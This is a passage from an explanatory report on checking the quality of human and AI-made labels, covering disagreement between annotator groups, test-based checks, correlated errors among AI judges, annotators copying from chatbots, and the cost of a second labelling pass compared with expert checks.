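Such experiments have exposed errors that duplicate labels would not have revealed, such as the false statements that Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers overlooked in confident answers. Controlling one feature can also improve training data. In Franzone and colleagues' legal data, an admission that the evidence was insufficient averaged about 11 tokens (words or pieces of words), while an attempted answer usually ran to about 100, so a model could learn to judge by length. The researchers rewrote the answers to make their lengths more similar. After training on the rewritten pairs,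 Ministral-8B picked the better answer in 82 per cent of test pairs, compared with 62 per cent after training on the originals. The researchers had rewritten the test answers in the same way, so the improvement may partly reflect the model's familiarity with the style.

It is hard to change only one feature. A longer version, for example, may also be clearer, which gives people a good reason to choose it. The method also tests only the features that somebody thought to vary.

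### A different group of annotators

Another way to expose a shared habit is to bring in people who are unlikely to have it. The developer gives the same random sample of items to two groups, such as crowdworkers and nurses, and at least two people from each group label every item. If the groups have different habits, people from different groups will agree less often than people from the same group.

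Suppose that on four fifths of the items, 95 per cent of both groups choose the same answer. On the remaining fifth, 95 per cent of crowdworkers choose the friendlier answer, while 95 per cent of nurses notice a wrong dose and choose the other. Two crowdworkers agree on 90.5 per cent of all items, as do two nurses, but a crowdworker and a nurse agree on only 74 per cent. The gap shows that the groups judge some items differently. Somebody still has to look at those items to find out which group is right.

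Better-trained annotators can cost less once discarded work is counted. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares annotators who decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5 per cent of the time and local students 80.8 per cent, though there were too few students for the difference to be statistically significant. The crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to throw out the work of 23 of the 41. That raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples, compared with $68.75 for the students.

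New people will not help if the problem is in the material itself. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three doctoral students, 165 crowdworkers and 13 AI models classify texts from 14 political science studies using the same instructions. The texts that divided the students also tended to divide the crowdworkers and the models. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose among the students and between the students and the models.

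A developer can vary the labelling conditions as well as the labellers. A second group might get reworded instructions, or unlimited time and permission to look things up. If their labels differ from the first group's, the original conditions were affecting the answers. An error that persists under every condition, such as a popular misconception that people don't think to look up, will still go undetected.

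### Outcomes that can be checked

Some labels can be checked against what happens in practice. Two annotators may agree that a program sorts lists correctly, but running it on a few lists can show that both are wrong. Like a check digit, such a test does not depend on how anyone reads the item. Running a test takes very little effort, and most of the work is in writing good ones.

The formula for expert checks also applies to testing programs. A program that fails on 1 per cent of possible inputs has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 random tests. Many faults are much rarer and appear only in special cases, such as an empty list, so a programmer has to think of those cases and test them deliberately. The tests may also be faulty, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified.

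Mathematicians can run a proof through a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The checker will reject a proof with a gap even if two mathematicians have both overlooked it. But it checks the statement as written in its own language, which may differ from what the writer meant. In the widely used checker Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because that number system has no negatives. A theorem carelessly translated from a textbook can therefore become a different theorem with a valid proof. People still have to read the statement, though it is usually far shorter than the proof.

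Developers can check most preference pairs only in part. For a pair of medical answers, the developer could look up the doses in a reference work and have annotators judge the tone. The doses and the tone would then need separate labels.

### An AI model as the second labeller

An AI model costs little, does not get tired and was trained on far more text than any annotator has read, but its value as a second labeller depends mainly on whether it makes errors on different items from the first labeller.

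Two models are often poor checks on each other because they can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In a larger collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Two people would probably also match more often than chance, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

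More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models after adjusting for accuracy. They also found that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. One judge from the Qwen family judged a smaller Qwen model correct on 71 per cent of questions and a Llama model correct on 67 per cent, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 per cent against 41.

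A larger panel adds less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for clustered samples, the nine votes were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1 per cent. On a test of preferences between chatbot answers, the nine judges were again worth about two. Dawid and Skene's method of weighting the votes did not help on the sentence task, where it scored 70.7 per cent against 72.0 for a simple majority.

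Kohli estimated that groups of people were worth about twice as many independent votes as the models. But this comparison favours people because the reference answer was the majority choice of 100 annotators, so an error that most people shared counted as correct.

It is unclear how much a different supplier helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 judges that were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most similar pairs came from different companies. The shopping panel still did better than any single judge on it, but in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. When models got a question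 wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

A person and a model usually make a better pair. Two studies from 2026 measured the correlation between their errors:

| | Two models | People and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related judgements | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Spotting AI-made legal evidence | 0.66 to 0.84 | 0.26 to 0.34 |

The first row comes from Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, and the second from *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which used 999 images. Shi and colleagues had three people judge each of 3,957 items and took their most common answer, which was right 62.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3 per cent of the time. On 15.5 per cent of the items, the model was right and the people's most common answer was wrong, so comparing the two answers would have exposed at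 least 41 per cent of the people's errors (15.5 out of 37.5).

Both were wrong on 22 per cent of the items, compared with the 13 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also found a positive correlation between the errors of people and models in forecasting. Telling models to disagree with people or to correct for human errors did not reliably remove the correlation.

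A second labeller's accuracy matters as well as its independence. If a model is wrong on 3 per cent of items, the model and an annotator can make the same error on at most 3 per cent, however similar their mistakes are. A very accurate model can therefore be a useful second labeller even if its few errors overlap heavily with people's, but the developer needs reference answers to confirm its accuracy.

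Franzone and colleagues' legal data show that a high agreement figure can carry little information. The researchers had four AI judges label 2,400 chatbot answers, and used one judge's labels to pick the better answer in each of 1,220 pairs. When they used the other judges' labels instead, 91.7 per cent of the preferences stayed the same and only 15 reversed.

But 957 of the pairs depended only on whether a chatbot had attempted an answer or declined, which the judges agreed on 99.9 per cent of the time. Only 56 pairs depended on whether the law was right. The judges' kappa was just 0.38 on whether the passages supported an answer. They did have outside information on legal correctness, because they compared each answer with a reference answer. Franzone and colleagues say that agreement among AI judges does not replace direct checks by legal experts.

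### When annotators consult chatbots

A developer who hires two people to label the same item may get two labels from the same model, because both people may use the same chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, and 44 had noticed answers that came from chatbots. The paper also cites a study in which 34 per cent of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site, admitted using chatbots to answer open-ended questions. People may use chatbots less often when they only have to click on a label.

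Suppose 34 per cent of annotators copy their labels from the same chatbot. About 12 per cent of items (0.34²) will then get both labels from it. If the annotators and the chatbot are each wrong on 10 per cent of items, and errors are otherwise independent, then among 10,000 items with two possible labels, the number given the same wrong label twice rises from 100 to about 204. The agreement rate also rises, from 82 to 84 per cent. Using different chatbots does not avoid the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

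Copying is harder to notice in labels than in writing because developers hope to see identical labels. Of the 44 researchers, 14 had become suspicious because several workers gave very similar answers.

Some teams deliberately show annotators a model's answer, a form of dependent verification. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, seeing the model's answer made people more confident but no faster. It also raised the model's measured accuracy, because the labels used to grade the model now included its own suggestions. Shi and colleagues found that, on items Sonnet got wrong, people working without help were right 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 20.6 per cent for people who saw three possible answers from Sonnet. They caution that this comparison does not prove the help caused the drop.

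Annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset, saw the model's answer only after recording their own. This keeps the first label independent of the model's answer, which can still reveal something the annotator missed. It does not prevent annotators from using a chatbot in another window.

### Two ways to spend the same money

Suppose a developer has 10,000 items with one label each and can afford 10,000 more labels. Those labels would cost about $9,300 at the crowdworker price in the pronoun study, $93.33 per 100 usable labels. The experts for *Multimodal RewardBench* earned $250 an hour. If an expert at that rate checks ten items an hour, each check costs $25, and $9,300 would pay for about 370 checks.

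The two earlier datasets, one with items of equal difficulty and one with items of uneven difficulty, illustrate the results of each choice. In both, annotators are wrong on 10 per cent of items. The table is based on the assumptions that the expert is always right and checks a random sample.

| | Equal difficulty | Uneven difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Second label for every item** | | |
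| Errors exposed by a disagreement | 900 | 324 |
| Shared errors missed | 100 | 676 |
| **370 expert checks** | | |
| Errors found that a second annotator would expose | 33 | 12 |
| Errors found that a second annotator would share | 4 | 25 |

The second pass is much better at finding slips and individual biases, but it doesn't correct them. Someone still has to settle the 1,800 disagreements in the first dataset or the 648 in the second. An expert would charge $45,000 or $16,200 for this, far more than the second pass costs. An ordinary third annotator would settle the 648 for about $600, but 925 of the 10,000 labels would still be wrong.

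The expert corrects only 37 labels in either dataset, but these corrections give a fair estimate of the error rate, 10 per cent with a margin of about 3 points. The agreement rate from a second pass would instead make the uneven dataset look better. If most of the 25 shared errors have one cause, the developer can also fix that cause and relabel the affected items.

The developer could start with the expert checks, then have an ordinary annotator label the same 370 items for about $350. If that annotator exposes about 33 of the 37 errors, a second pass over the whole dataset is probably worth paying for. If the annotator exposes only 12, a second pass would miss most of the remaining errors.
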